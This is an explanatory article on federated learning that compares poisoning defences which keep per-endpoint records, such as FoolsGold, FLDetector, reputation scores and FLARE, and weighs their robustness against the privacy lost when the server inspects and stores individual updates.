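# Privacy and state-based defences in federated learning: the cost of letting the server inspect gradients

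## Federated learning, poisoned updates and who can see what

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the result to a server, which averages the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple has used it for speech personalisation in Siri. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also cite systems in which hospitals train on medical records and banks train fraud detectors on payment data.

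Each participant, called an endpoint here (many papers write "client" or "worker"), sends the server a vector of numbers called an update. The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check whether an endpoint trained honestly. But an update depends on the data behind it, so anyone who can read the update may learn something about that data. To catch dishonest endpoints, the server can inspect their updates. In a state-based defence, it also keeps a record of each endpoint from earlier rounds, which helps it decide how much weight to give the next update. To prevent leaks, random noise can blur the updates and cryptography can hide them, but the server cannot inspect updates it cannot read.

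### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, often thousands of them. A typical round runs as follows.

1. The server selects some of the available endpoints. Phones usually volunteer only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. The server sends each selected endpoint the current model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$, with instructions for training it.
3. Endpoint $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
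4. The endpoints send their updates back. Once enough have reported, the server may drop the stragglers.
5. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the endpoints in the round, so an endpoint with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100.

This formula requires the server only to compute a weighted sum of the updates, and the result does not depend on who sent which update. McMahan and colleagues concluded that the server has no reason to store updates after applying them, and that endpoints could send them without identifying information, for instance over an anonymity network such as Tor. A state-based defence gives up both privacy advantages.

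Updates come in two forms. In the simpler scheme, FedSGD, each endpoint computes a single gradient, the vector pointing in the direction in which the model's error on the local data rises fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model one small step the opposite way. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each endpoint takes many such steps before it reports. An endpoint that makes $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps, so a phone with 600 examples, batches of ten and five passes takes 300. In the 2016 experiments, FedAvg needed between 10 and 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised one-step training, a large reduction where slow uploads are the bottleneck. Someone who obtains a single gradient and the current model knows the exact point at which the endpoint computed it, whereas a multi-step change shows only where local training began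 and ended, not the models in between.

The setting matters as much as the algorithm. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" training on phones from "cross-silo" training among organisations. Cross-device training may involve anywhere from a million to ten billion phones, of which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. The survey assumes that a phone will probably take part only once in a given task, and that the server does not address phones by any identifier. Cross-silo training involves between two and a hundred organisations, which are nearly always online. Each organisation has an identifier and can take part in every round.

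This difference is large for a defence that relies on records, because a phone's record can be very short. Daly and colleagues report that when Google's older keyboard system trained an English model for 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each, no phone could have taken part more than eight times, and its appearances were at least 561 rounds apart. A hospital in a ten-member consortium would have sent 5,000 updates over the same number of rounds.

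### What a poisoned update can do

Poisoning is sending updates intended to damage the shared model or plant a chosen behaviour in it. An attacker can corrupt the training data on an endpoint and then train normally, or skip the training and send any vector. The attacker can also gain influence by enrolling more endpoints under secretly coordinated identities, known as sybils.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an attack can need very few sybils. They trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ten honest endpoints that each held the images of just one digit. Training ran for 3,000 rounds, and in every round each endpoint computed one update from 50 randomly chosen examples. They then repeated the run with one or two sybils added, whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s.

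| | No sybils | One sybil | Two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on the digit 1 | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of 1s classified as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

With two sybils, the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s and none correctly. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so an operator who looked mainly at those would have had little cause for alarm. The attack worked because only one honest endpoint held any 1s, and two sybils, each with equal weight, submitted updates that opposed it.

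That set-up favours the attacker. If thousands of phones held examples of the digit, the attacker would have to outweigh all of them on it, and two sybils would fail. But Fung and colleagues assume an attacker who can create as many accounts as the attack needs, so the number of honest endpoints offers no lasting protection. Weighting updates by the number of examples doesn't help either, because an attacker can inflate that number by copying the same data many times.

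The server has few ways to notice poisoned updates. It cannot look at the training data, and in the setting that Fung and colleagues study it has no clean test data either, so it can only examine the updates themselves. Even honest updates vary a good deal from round to round, because each reflects a small random batch. Fung and colleagues propose a defence called FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of endpoints whose updates, accumulated over the rounds, point in suspiciously similar directions. To do this, the server must know which endpoint sent each update and link it to that endpoint's earlier updates.

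A server can also check the device instead of inspecting the update. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google production system in which phones take part anonymously. The system uses Android's remote attestation to check that the phone and the app are genuine, which gives some protection against compromised devices. Attestation does not stop someone from using many genuine phones to steer the model, a problem the paper mentions but does not address.

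### Who can read an update

When McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning, they noted in a footnote that if a model's inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. How much an attacker can recover from larger models is a separate question, and the first question is who could be in a position to try. An interceptor is anyone other than the endpoint who obtains the endpoint's readable updates or its record. The obstacles differ greatly from one potential interceptor to another.

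Someone listening on the network is the easiest to defend against. Ordinary transport encryption, such as the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, makes the update unreadable to anyone without the key as it travels between the endpoint and the server. Google's 2019 system encrypted all its network traffic, whether or not it used any further protection.

The protection ends at the server, which decrypts each update on arrival because it has to add them up. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes this as the typical arrangement, in which the server aggregates unencrypted parameters and can see every endpoint's model. Researchers usually study an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025),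 most deployed systems rest on that assumption. A malicious server could also alter the model it sends out so that the updates leak more.

Even if the company that runs the server is trusted, individual staff or intruders could still see the updates. Avent and colleagues put both groups in the same row of their table of threats. Anyone with full administrative access, whether by design or by breaking in, can inspect every message the server receives in every round. Transport encryption doesn't prevent this, because they can read the updates after decryption.

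Storing updates gives attackers more opportunity to steal them, because they no longer need access during the round. In Google's 2019 design, the server kept updates in memory and wrote nothing to permanent storage until it had combined them, so there were no logs of individual phones' updates to steal. Apple's engineers, in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), likewise judged that storing individual updates raises the risk from attacks in the data centre. Their system does store them briefly, but only after each phone has added noise to its update and encrypted it with a key used for only one round. The aggregation service then receives the updates in random order, decrypts them in memory and keeps its own key only temporarily.

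A state-based defence undoes many of these precautions. It has to keep its record after the round ends, so that there is a history to compare with, and label the record so that it can be linked to one endpoint. Training runs are also long. One Japanese keyboard model in Google's older system took 38 days to train, so a record kept for the whole run would have stayed on the server for more than a month.

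The remaining observers, the other endpoints, see much less. An endpoint that takes part in successive rounds can subtract one shared model from the next to obtain the averaged update, as Fung and colleagues note, but it cannot read any single endpoint's contribution. The average combines updates from thousands of phones in a large fleet, but in a very small group it may hide almost nothing. If two hospitals train together and each knows how much data the other has, each can subtract its own share from the average and recover the other's update exactly. Transport encryption does not prevent this, because the endpoints are the intended recipients of the model.

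Transport encryption therefore stops only the eavesdropper. In *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) class eavesdropping as a security threat and leakage from the updates as a privacy threat, and they expect a privacy protection to hold even when the attacker already has the weights and gradients. The Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar view in a guest post for the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It tells organisations to assess the risk that an attacker observes a single endpoint's update or the changes in a model over time, and lists TLS as one of the measures they could combine with federated learning.

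### Telling endpoints apart and hiding them

Two techniques protect against observers that transport encryption does not stop. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which endpoints disguise their updates so that the server can recover only the sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) gives an example in which the server would learn that one or more users had typed a certain word, but not which users.

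Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a calculation can reveal about any one person or endpoint. Systems achieve it by clipping each contribution to a maximum size and adding random noise.

Google's older keyboard system used both because, according to Daly and colleagues, the design treated the server as untrusted, and the server could directly access what phones uploaded. In Google's newer system, phones instead send encrypted training data to protected hardware.

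Differential privacy and secure aggregation both hinder a defence like FoolsGold, though to different degrees. The noise in differential privacy blurs the differences between endpoints, but the clipping also limits how far one poisoned update can push the model, which helps the defender somewhat. Secure aggregation leaves the server with no individual updates to compare. Official advice can recommend conflicting measures. In a report published by the European Union (2025), its data protection supervisor and the Spanish regulator say that developers can usually mitigate data poisoning by checking the updates from devices for statistical anomalies. Two pages later, they recommend secure aggregation so that no one ever sees the individual parameters.

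In 2018, Fung and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming an honest server that can observe every endpoint's update in every round. Their threat model rules out secure aggregation. In 2019, the survey by Avent and colleagues described the tension between privacy and robustness as an open research problem. They wrote that secure aggregation generally makes defences harder to build because the server sees only the aggregate. In their summary, they wrote more broadly that "protecting participant identity can be at odds with detecting adversarial participants". They judged existing techniques impractical and called for new algorithms that would need less computation and communication.

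## How defences build a record of each endpoint

Most defences against poisoning keep no record of endpoints between rounds. They use robust aggregation, meaning any rule for combining updates that limits the effect of bad ones. For instance, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the updates instead of the average, and Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compare 17 defences and mark only three as using history: FoolsGold, DeepSight and centred clipping.

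Centred clipping shows that a server can use history without tracking individuals. The server stores the combined update from the previous round, $v$, and limits how far each new update $x_i$ can pull the next one away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of $v$ counts in full, while one at distance $3\tau$ keeps only a third of its deviation from $v$. The server stores only a group total, so the endpoints could remain anonymous. The method also assumes that each endpoint sends a running average of its own gradients, known as momentum, so part of the memory stays with the endpoint.

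State-based defences keep a record of each endpoint on the server. Depending on the defence, this record may be anything from a single number to a full vector.

### FoolsGold: adding up the updates

Fung and colleagues base FoolsGold on an assumption about data. Honest endpoints hold different data, so their updates tend to point in different directions. Sybils share a goal, so their updates tend to point the same way. Random variation can hide this pattern in a single round, but over many rounds it tends to cancel out while the shared goal accumulates. The server therefore adds together everything that endpoint $i$ has sent:

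$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

It then measures the angle between each pair of records with cosine similarity:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{R_i \cdot R_j}{\lVert R_i\rVert\,\lVert R_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for records that point the same way, 0 for records at right angles and −1 for records that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the records' length. This is useful because an attacker can rescale an update freely, but turning it away from the target weakens the attack.

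This comparison gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model. Fung and colleagues call these indicative features and identify them by their large values in the model's output layer. Without this step, two sybils could add opposite noise to parameters that hardly affect the model, such as those for the black border around a handwritten digit. Their updates would look different but have the same combined effect. In a test on the MNIST digits, this attack worked when the comparison used every parameter and failed when it used fewer than a tenth of them. When it used only one in a hundred, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest endpoints also started to look alike.

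Let $v_i$ be the highest similarity between endpoint $i$ and any other endpoint. A high value is grounds for suspicion, but an honest endpoint can resemble a sybil by accident, especially if it holds the data that the attack targets. FoolsGold deals with this through a step called pardoning. Whenever $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, the server shrinks the similarity it uses to judge endpoint $i$:

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

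The server then gives each endpoint a provisional weight, $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$. It divides every weight by the largest, so at least one endpoint keeps its full influence. This rescaling is reasonable only if at least one endpoint is honest.

The last adjustment uses the logit function, which pushes middling weights towards the extremes:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

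The server sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharply the function separates endpoints, and Fung and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$. At that value, a provisional weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

This step matters most when there are many sybils. Without it, sybils with a similarity of 0.98 would each keep a weight of 0.02, so 990 of them would have a combined weight of 19.8, against 10 for ten honest endpoints.

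Pardoning can also greatly increase an honest endpoint's weight. Suppose an honest endpoint's closest match is a sybil, with a similarity of 0.6, and the sybil's own closest match has a similarity of 0.95. Without pardoning, the honest endpoint's provisional weight is 0.4, which the logit step cuts to 0.09. With pardoning, the similarity drops to 0.38 and the final weight is 0.99.

Finally, the server applies the weights to the current round's updates:

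$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

FoolsGold uses the record only to weight the new update. It does not remove what a sybil contributed before the server detected it.

### A worked example

In a simple example, three endpoints, A, B and C, train a model with two equally important parameters. A is honest, but B and C are sybils whose owner wants to increase the second parameter.

| Endpoint | Round 1 | Round 2 | Record after round 2 |
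|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B (sybil) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C (sybil) | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |

The sybils hide their goal behind a large movement in the first parameter. In the first round, B moves it one way and C moves it the other, and in the second round they swap directions. The two movements cancel in the sum, so the disguise does not weaken the attack. With no defence, the three updates add up to (1, 2) in each round, and the sybils get the push they wanted.

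In either round alone, the cosine between B's and C's updates is $(-4 + 1)/5 = -0.6$, so they look dissimilar. But the disguise also cancels within each record, so both records are (0, 2) and their cosine is 1. A's record is at right angles to both, so its similarity to them is 0. The provisional weights are therefore 1 for A and 0 for B and C, and the logit step leaves them unchanged. The server applies only A's update, (1, 0).

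A version of FoolsGold without records would miss sybils and also strip the honest endpoint, A, of its influence in both rounds. In round 1, A's update happens to point in nearly the same direction as B's, with a cosine of 0.89. A and B would both lose their weight as suspected partners, and C would keep its full influence. In round 2, A and C would lose their weight for the same reason, leaving B in control.

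The version with records makes the same mistake in round 1, when each record contains only one update. A record takes time to become useful, and the attacker can do damage in the meantime. Using only two parameters exaggerates the problem, since chance resemblances are much less likely with thousands of parameters.

### What the FoolsGold tests measured

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits (ten honest endpoints), faces (ten), network traffic (23) and product reviews (50). Each class of data belonged to a single endpoint. The attacks ranged from a single poisoner to 990 sybils. In that largest attack, on the digit task, the sybils outnumbered the honest endpoints 99 to one and all tried to make the model classify 1s as 7s.

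FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks, including the one with 990 sybils, and kept the model's accuracy high. A larger group of sybils was easier to catch because it gave the server more matching pairs. Multi-Krum, which discards the updates furthest from their neighbours, failed once sybils made up more than about a third of the endpoints, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of sybils.

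FoolsGold was weak against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. In the network-traffic task with one poisoner, it also penalised an honest endpoint as if it were colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding a second defence for such cases. When they combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, the two defences stopped a simultaneous attack by five sybils and a lone poisoner.

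FoolsGold assumes that honest endpoints hold different data, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues list it as a defence for that setting. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the later version of the FoolsGold paper by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, reports that it also worked well when honest endpoints held similar data. Across 50 combinations of overlap on the digit and face tasks, the five sybils never got more than 1.2% of the targeted images misclassified. Even honest endpoints with the same mix of data drew different random batches, while the sybils' false labels gave their updates a common direction.

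But we can learn little from these results about the value of a record, because Fung and colleagues switched off the history in the main tests, along with the filter for indicative features. The server compared only the updates from the current round. Since it still defeated 990 sybils, comparing updates within one round can be enough when the sybils train on the same false labels and don't try to look different.

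Only a separate test measured the effect of the history. Five sybils attacked the digit model with data that was 80% poisoned, and every endpoint computed each update from a single image, which made the updates vary as much as possible. FoolsGold blocked the attack only when its history was switched on. This supports the reasoning behind the record, but the test covered one attack on a one-layer model of handwritten digits, a narrower range than the tests of FoolsGold as a whole. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found that about 30% of the defence papers they reviewed used only MNIST, which they consider intrinsically robust.

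Fung and colleagues tested the other two parts in the same way. Without the logit step, the 990 sybils succeeded. Without pardoning, the attack on the network-traffic model still failed, but the model made more mistakes on the targeted class because the server penalised honest endpoints.

The calculation takes under 1.5 seconds with 50 endpoints, but the work grows with the number of pairs. There are 1,225 pairs with 50 endpoints and 499,500 with 1,000.

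### FLDetector: predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each endpoint with its own past gradients, whereas FoolsGold compares endpoints with one another. For simplicity, they assume that an honest endpoint computes one gradient per round on all its data. Because the data stays the same, the gradient changes only when the shared model changes. If the server can estimate how gradients respond to changes in the model, it can predict what an honest endpoint will send next.

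Calculus gives the exact relation between the gradient $g_i^t$ that endpoint $i$ computes in round $t$ and its previous one:

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_i^t$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the endpoint's error, or how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves in each direction. The server cannot calculate this matrix without the endpoint's data. It estimates a single matrix, $\hat H^t$, for everyone by looking at how the combined update changed as the model moved over the last $N$ rounds. A standard method called L-BFGS makes this estimate without writing out the whole matrix, which would be enormous. The server's prediction is then:

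$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

A model with one parameter shows how this exposes a dishonest endpoint. Suppose the curvature is 2 and the model has just moved by −0.5. An honest endpoint whose last gradient was 4 should now send $4 + 2 \times (-0.5) = 3$. A malicious endpoint with the same data flips the sign of every update, so it sent −4 last time and now sends −3. The server predicts $-4 + 2 \times (-0.5) = -5$ and finds an error of 2, because the flipped gradient rose by 1 when it should have fallen by 1.

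For each endpoint, the server measures the distance between prediction and update, $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^t - g_i^t\rVert$. It divides this by the total for all endpoints, because predictions are harder in some rounds than in others, and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds to get a suspicion score:

$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1} \frac{d_i^{t-r}}{\sum_k d_k^{t-r}}$$

The server then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster by comparing them with randomly scattered values. If they do, it splits the endpoints into two groups, treats the group with the higher average score as malicious, removes it and restarts the training. FLDetector doesn't need to catch every attacker, because a robust rule such as the median still works when a few remain.

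Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 image collection with 100 endpoints, 28 of them malicious, and a window of ten rounds. They used four attacks. The untargeted attack tries to ruin the model's overall performance. The other three plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. In the scaling attack, malicious endpoints enlarge their updates. In the distributed attack, each malicious endpoint trains on only part of the pattern. An attack called A Little Is Enough keeps the poisoned updates within the normal range of variation.

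| Attack | Correctly classified endpoints, plain average | Attackers missed, plain average | Correctly classified endpoints, median | Attackers missed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Scaling | 88% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 89% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 80% | 36% | 87% | 7% |

FLDetector worked better when the server combined updates by taking their median. Zhang, Cao and colleagues suggest that poisoned updates distort a plain average and therefore the curvature estimate. With the median, the untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and removing the endpoints that FLDetector flagged restored it to 65.9%. Removing them also reduced the success rate of the A Little Is Enough attack from 95.2% to 1.8%.

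Attackers that escape detection can still do harm if the server uses a plain average, because a single attacker can be enough to plant a backdoor. In the scaling attack on MNIST, FLDetector missed 11% of the malicious endpoints, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

When Zhang, Cao and colleagues removed the curvature estimate and predicted that each endpoint would repeat its last update, the simpler version matched the full method on some attacks but failed badly on others. On handwriting from 300 writers, with the median as the aggregation rule, it classified 26% of endpoints correctly under the A Little Is Enough attack, compared with 100% for the full method.

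Newer attacks are harder to detect. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested FLDetector against Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that mainly changes parameters honest endpoints rarely update. FLDetector classified between 78% and 91% of endpoints correctly across five image datasets, and on MNIST it wrongly flagged 45% of honest endpoints as malicious. Against another attack on CIFAR-10, it classified 68% of endpoints correctly and missed 36% of the attackers. These results better reflect its current performance than the near-perfect scores from 2022.

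The method also depends on frequent contact with each endpoint. In the original experiments, every endpoint took part in every round. That could suit a group of hospitals, but not Google's older keyboard system, where hundreds of rounds passed before a phone took part again. In that time the model would have changed so much that the phone's last update would be a poor basis for a prediction.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also state that "the server is not compromised". This assumption protects the integrity of the calculation but not the endpoint's privacy, because an honest-but-curious server would run FLDetector correctly while reading every update and keeping the latest one from each endpoint.

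### Reputation scores

A reputation system reduces an endpoint's history to a score that rises with normal-looking updates and falls with suspicious ones. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, offer a simple version for mobile networks. The server first finds the geometric median of the submitted models, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then measures the distance $D_j$ from each endpoint's model to that point and turns it into a mark for the round:

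$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_j \le T_{\text{low}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{T_{\text{high}} - D_j}{T_{\text{high}} - T_{\text{low}}} & \text{if } T_{\text{low}} < D_j < T_{\text{high}} \\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } D_j \ge T_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

With the standard thresholds of 3 and 7, a model at distance 2 gets a mark of 1, a model at distance 5 gets 0.5 and a model at distance 8 gets 0. The server blends this mark into the endpoint's reputation, $r_j$:

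$$r_j^{(t+1)} = \rho\, r_j^{(t)} + (1-\rho)\,\phi_j$$

The setting $\rho$ determines how slowly a reputation changes. With $\rho = 0.9$, an endpoint with a perfect reputation of 1 would drop to 0.9 after one very unusual update and to 0.35 after ten in a row. The server weights each model in the final average by $r_j\phi_j$, the endpoint's reputation multiplied by its current mark. An endpoint therefore cannot use a good reputation to push through a model far from the rest. A bad reputation still reduces an endpoint's influence after its updates start to look normal.

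Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier of network traffic with ten endpoints, seven of them malicious. The full system reached 98.66% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 84.77% without the reputation and to 78.52% when the server used the reputation but ignored the current mark. A score based on past behaviour helps little in the first rounds, before the attackers have lost their reputation, and the test lasted only 20 rounds.

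The defence can survive a malicious majority only if the attackers send different models, as they may when some flip labels and others add noise. If seven of ten endpoints sent the same poisoned model, the geometric median would be that model, and the server would mark down the three honest endpoints.

The choice of thresholds also affects accuracy. When Sheikhi and colleagues raised them from 3 and 7 to 10 and 20, accuracy fell to 55.35%. They attribute the drop to excessive penalties on honest endpoints, but higher thresholds make their formula more lenient, so a more likely explanation is that poisoned models got through.

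*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system that stores much more and combines three scores for each endpoint. The first is the cosine similarity between its new update and a running average of its own past updates. The second falls when the new update lies unusually far from the other updates in the round. The third reflects how regularly the endpoint takes part and how much its response time varies, so the server also keeps a log of behaviour unrelated to the content of the updates.

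The server computes a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights that change during training. It gives full trust to endpoints above a threshold, reduces the influence of those below it and excludes those below half the threshold. Each endpoint starts with a reputation of 0.5, which rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one, so an endpoint needs three good rounds to make up for one suspicious round. In the published procedure, however, the server calculates a new combined score whenever the endpoint takes part again, which overwrites this adjustment. The penalty therefore mainly affects whether the server selects the endpoint for the next round.

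Younesi and colleagues ran FLARE with 100 endpoints for 200 rounds, choosing ten per round, so an average endpoint took part about 20 times. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of endpoints sending random noise, the model reached 88.6% accuracy. Without the score for consistency with past updates, accuracy fell to 83.2%. It fell more, to 79.9%, when the server could not reduce an endpoint's influence gradually, a step that does not itself require a history.

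FLARE did much worse against A Little Is Enough. Younesi and colleagues report an F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.863 on MNIST but only 0.293 on CIFAR-10 and 0.226 on a collection of house numbers. They say these scores measure how well FLARE detects attackers. But the same table lists 0.958 for MNIST with no attackers to detect, so the scores may instead measure how well the model classifies images. Under either reading, attackers who stay within normal variation do serious damage.

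### What the methods require

All these methods need access to individual updates. In the later FoolsGold paper, Fung and colleagues extend this point to any defence in which the server observes malicious updates, writing of secure aggregation that "we must assume that these types of obfuscations are not used". Even Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, which stores only one number per endpoint, needs each full model to calculate that number.

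These defences also need to recognise an endpoint when it returns. If an attacker can leave and rejoin under a new identity, that identity starts with an empty record or a neutral score. FLARE avoids this problem by assuming that endpoints cannot forge identities. FoolsGold allows for any number of sybils, but each one must keep its identity long enough to build up a record.

Storage varies more. FoolsGold compares only the output layer, so its record can be much smaller than the model. For the one-layer digit classifier, that layer is the whole model, but it has only 7,840 parameters. FLDetector needs the whole of each endpoint's last update. Zhang, Cao and colleagues give a storage figure that covers only the shared history behind the curvature estimate, not these updates. FLARE's running averages are also as large as the model. For the CIFAR-10 model, with 11.2 million parameters, 100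 of them would take about 4.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The table also shows which parts of each calculation are linear, meaning they only add vectors or multiply them by numbers the server already knows. Linearity affects how easily a defence could work with hidden updates. Secure aggregation can give the server a sum of updates, but a sum does not reveal the angle or distance between two of them.

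| | FoolsGold | FLDetector | Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored for each endpoint** | Sum of all its updates | Its last update and recent prediction errors | One reputation score | Running average of its updates, scores, participation and response times |
| **Main calculation** | Similarity between every pair of records | Distance between predicted and actual update, then clustering | Distance from the geometric median, then a running score | Similarity to its own past, distance from the group and regularity |
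| **Linear parts** | Summing updates; adding them up once the weights are known | Subtracting the update from its prediction, once the server has the curvature term | Averaging marks over time; adding up models once the weights are known | Averaging past updates; adding up updates once the weights are known |
| **Non-linear parts** | Cosine, maximum, pardoning and logit | Distance, normalisation and clustering; the curvature estimate, which uses only group totals | Geometric median, distance and thresholds | Cosine, distance, exponential penalty and thresholds |
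| **Lasting identity** | Yes | Yes, with an update from the previous round | Yes | Yes |
| **Individual values** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Storage per endpoint** | One vector, at least the size of the output layer | One vector the size of the model and about ten numbers | One number | One vector the size of the model and a short log |

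## What a record adds, and how attackers exploit it

The main argument for keeping a record despite the loss of privacy comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021). ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything at all.) The paper proved that attackers can defeat any rule that judges each round separately. The attackers send small errors that look like ordinary noise in a single round but add up over many.

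### Why judging each round separately can fail

The theorem covers permutation-invariant rules, whose results don't change if the updates are shuffled among the endpoints within each round. Memoryless rules such as the median and Krum qualify because they never use the endpoints' labels. A rule that stores only group totals also qualifies. Centred clipping is such a rule when endpoints send plain gradients, and it lost accuracy along with the others under the attack A Little Is Enough. To fall outside the theorem, a defence has to link updates from the same endpoint.

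Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all $n$ endpoints compute noisy gradients of the same error function $f$. The noise averages out to zero and has variance of at most $\sigma^2$. A fraction $\delta$ of the endpoints are malicious, and these stay the same throughout and know everything the others compute. If $\delta n \ge 4(1 + \log t)$, then for any permutation-invariant rule there is a training problem on which the model $\tilde{x}_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

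$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^\star) \ge \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the model's expected error and the lowest possible error, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the function curves around its lowest point. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". Since $t$ does not appear on the right, further training cannot close the gap. The bound is a fixed floor that grows without limit only as $\mu$ approaches zero, although the paper's introduction describes it as eventual divergence.

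The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose 100 endpoints train a model with a single parameter, $x$. In an honest group, each endpoint usually computes the gradient $x$, but in each round it has a 4% chance of drawing an unusual batch and computing $x - 5$ instead. The average gradient is $x - 0.2$, so the best model is $x = 0.2$.

In an infiltrated group, 76 honest endpoints always compute $x$, so the best model is $x = 0$. The other 24 are malicious. In each round, about four of them send $x - 5$ and the rest send $x$. The number sending $x - 5$ varies as it would in the honest group. The condition on $\delta n$ ensures there are enough attackers to imitate even a round in which unusually many endpoints in the honest group send $x - 5$.

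Either way, the server receives about 96 copies of $x$ and four of $x - 5$. Discarding the unusual gradients would ignore real data in the honest group, while keeping them would follow the attackers in the infiltrated one. The server can tell the two groups apart if it records what each endpoint sends. After 50 rounds it has received about 200 unusual gradients. In the honest group, each endpoint has sent about two of them. In the infiltrated group, 24 endpoints have sent about eight each and the others have sent none.

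The assumption that everyone draws from the same data makes the negative result stronger, because the rules fail even in this easy case. But it also makes the record look more reliable than it would be if participants' data differed. If 24 hospitals treated a rare disease, their unusual gradients would accumulate just as attackers' gradients do, and a server that relied on its records could mistake the hospitals for attackers.

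Larger batches would lower the floor without any records, because they would shrink the noise. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, so each endpoint's total work would grow with $T^2$. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 rounds would need about a million gradient calculations per endpoint instead of 1,000.

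### Keeping the memory on the endpoint

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, in which each endpoint keeps its own history. It sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_i^t = (1-\beta)\,g_i^t + \beta\,m_i^{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients and cuts the variance of the honest noise to about a hundredth, so noise with a typical size of 1 shrinks to about 0.1. An attacker's steady bias of 0.5, which is easy to hide in single gradients, does not shrink and therefore stands out in the average.

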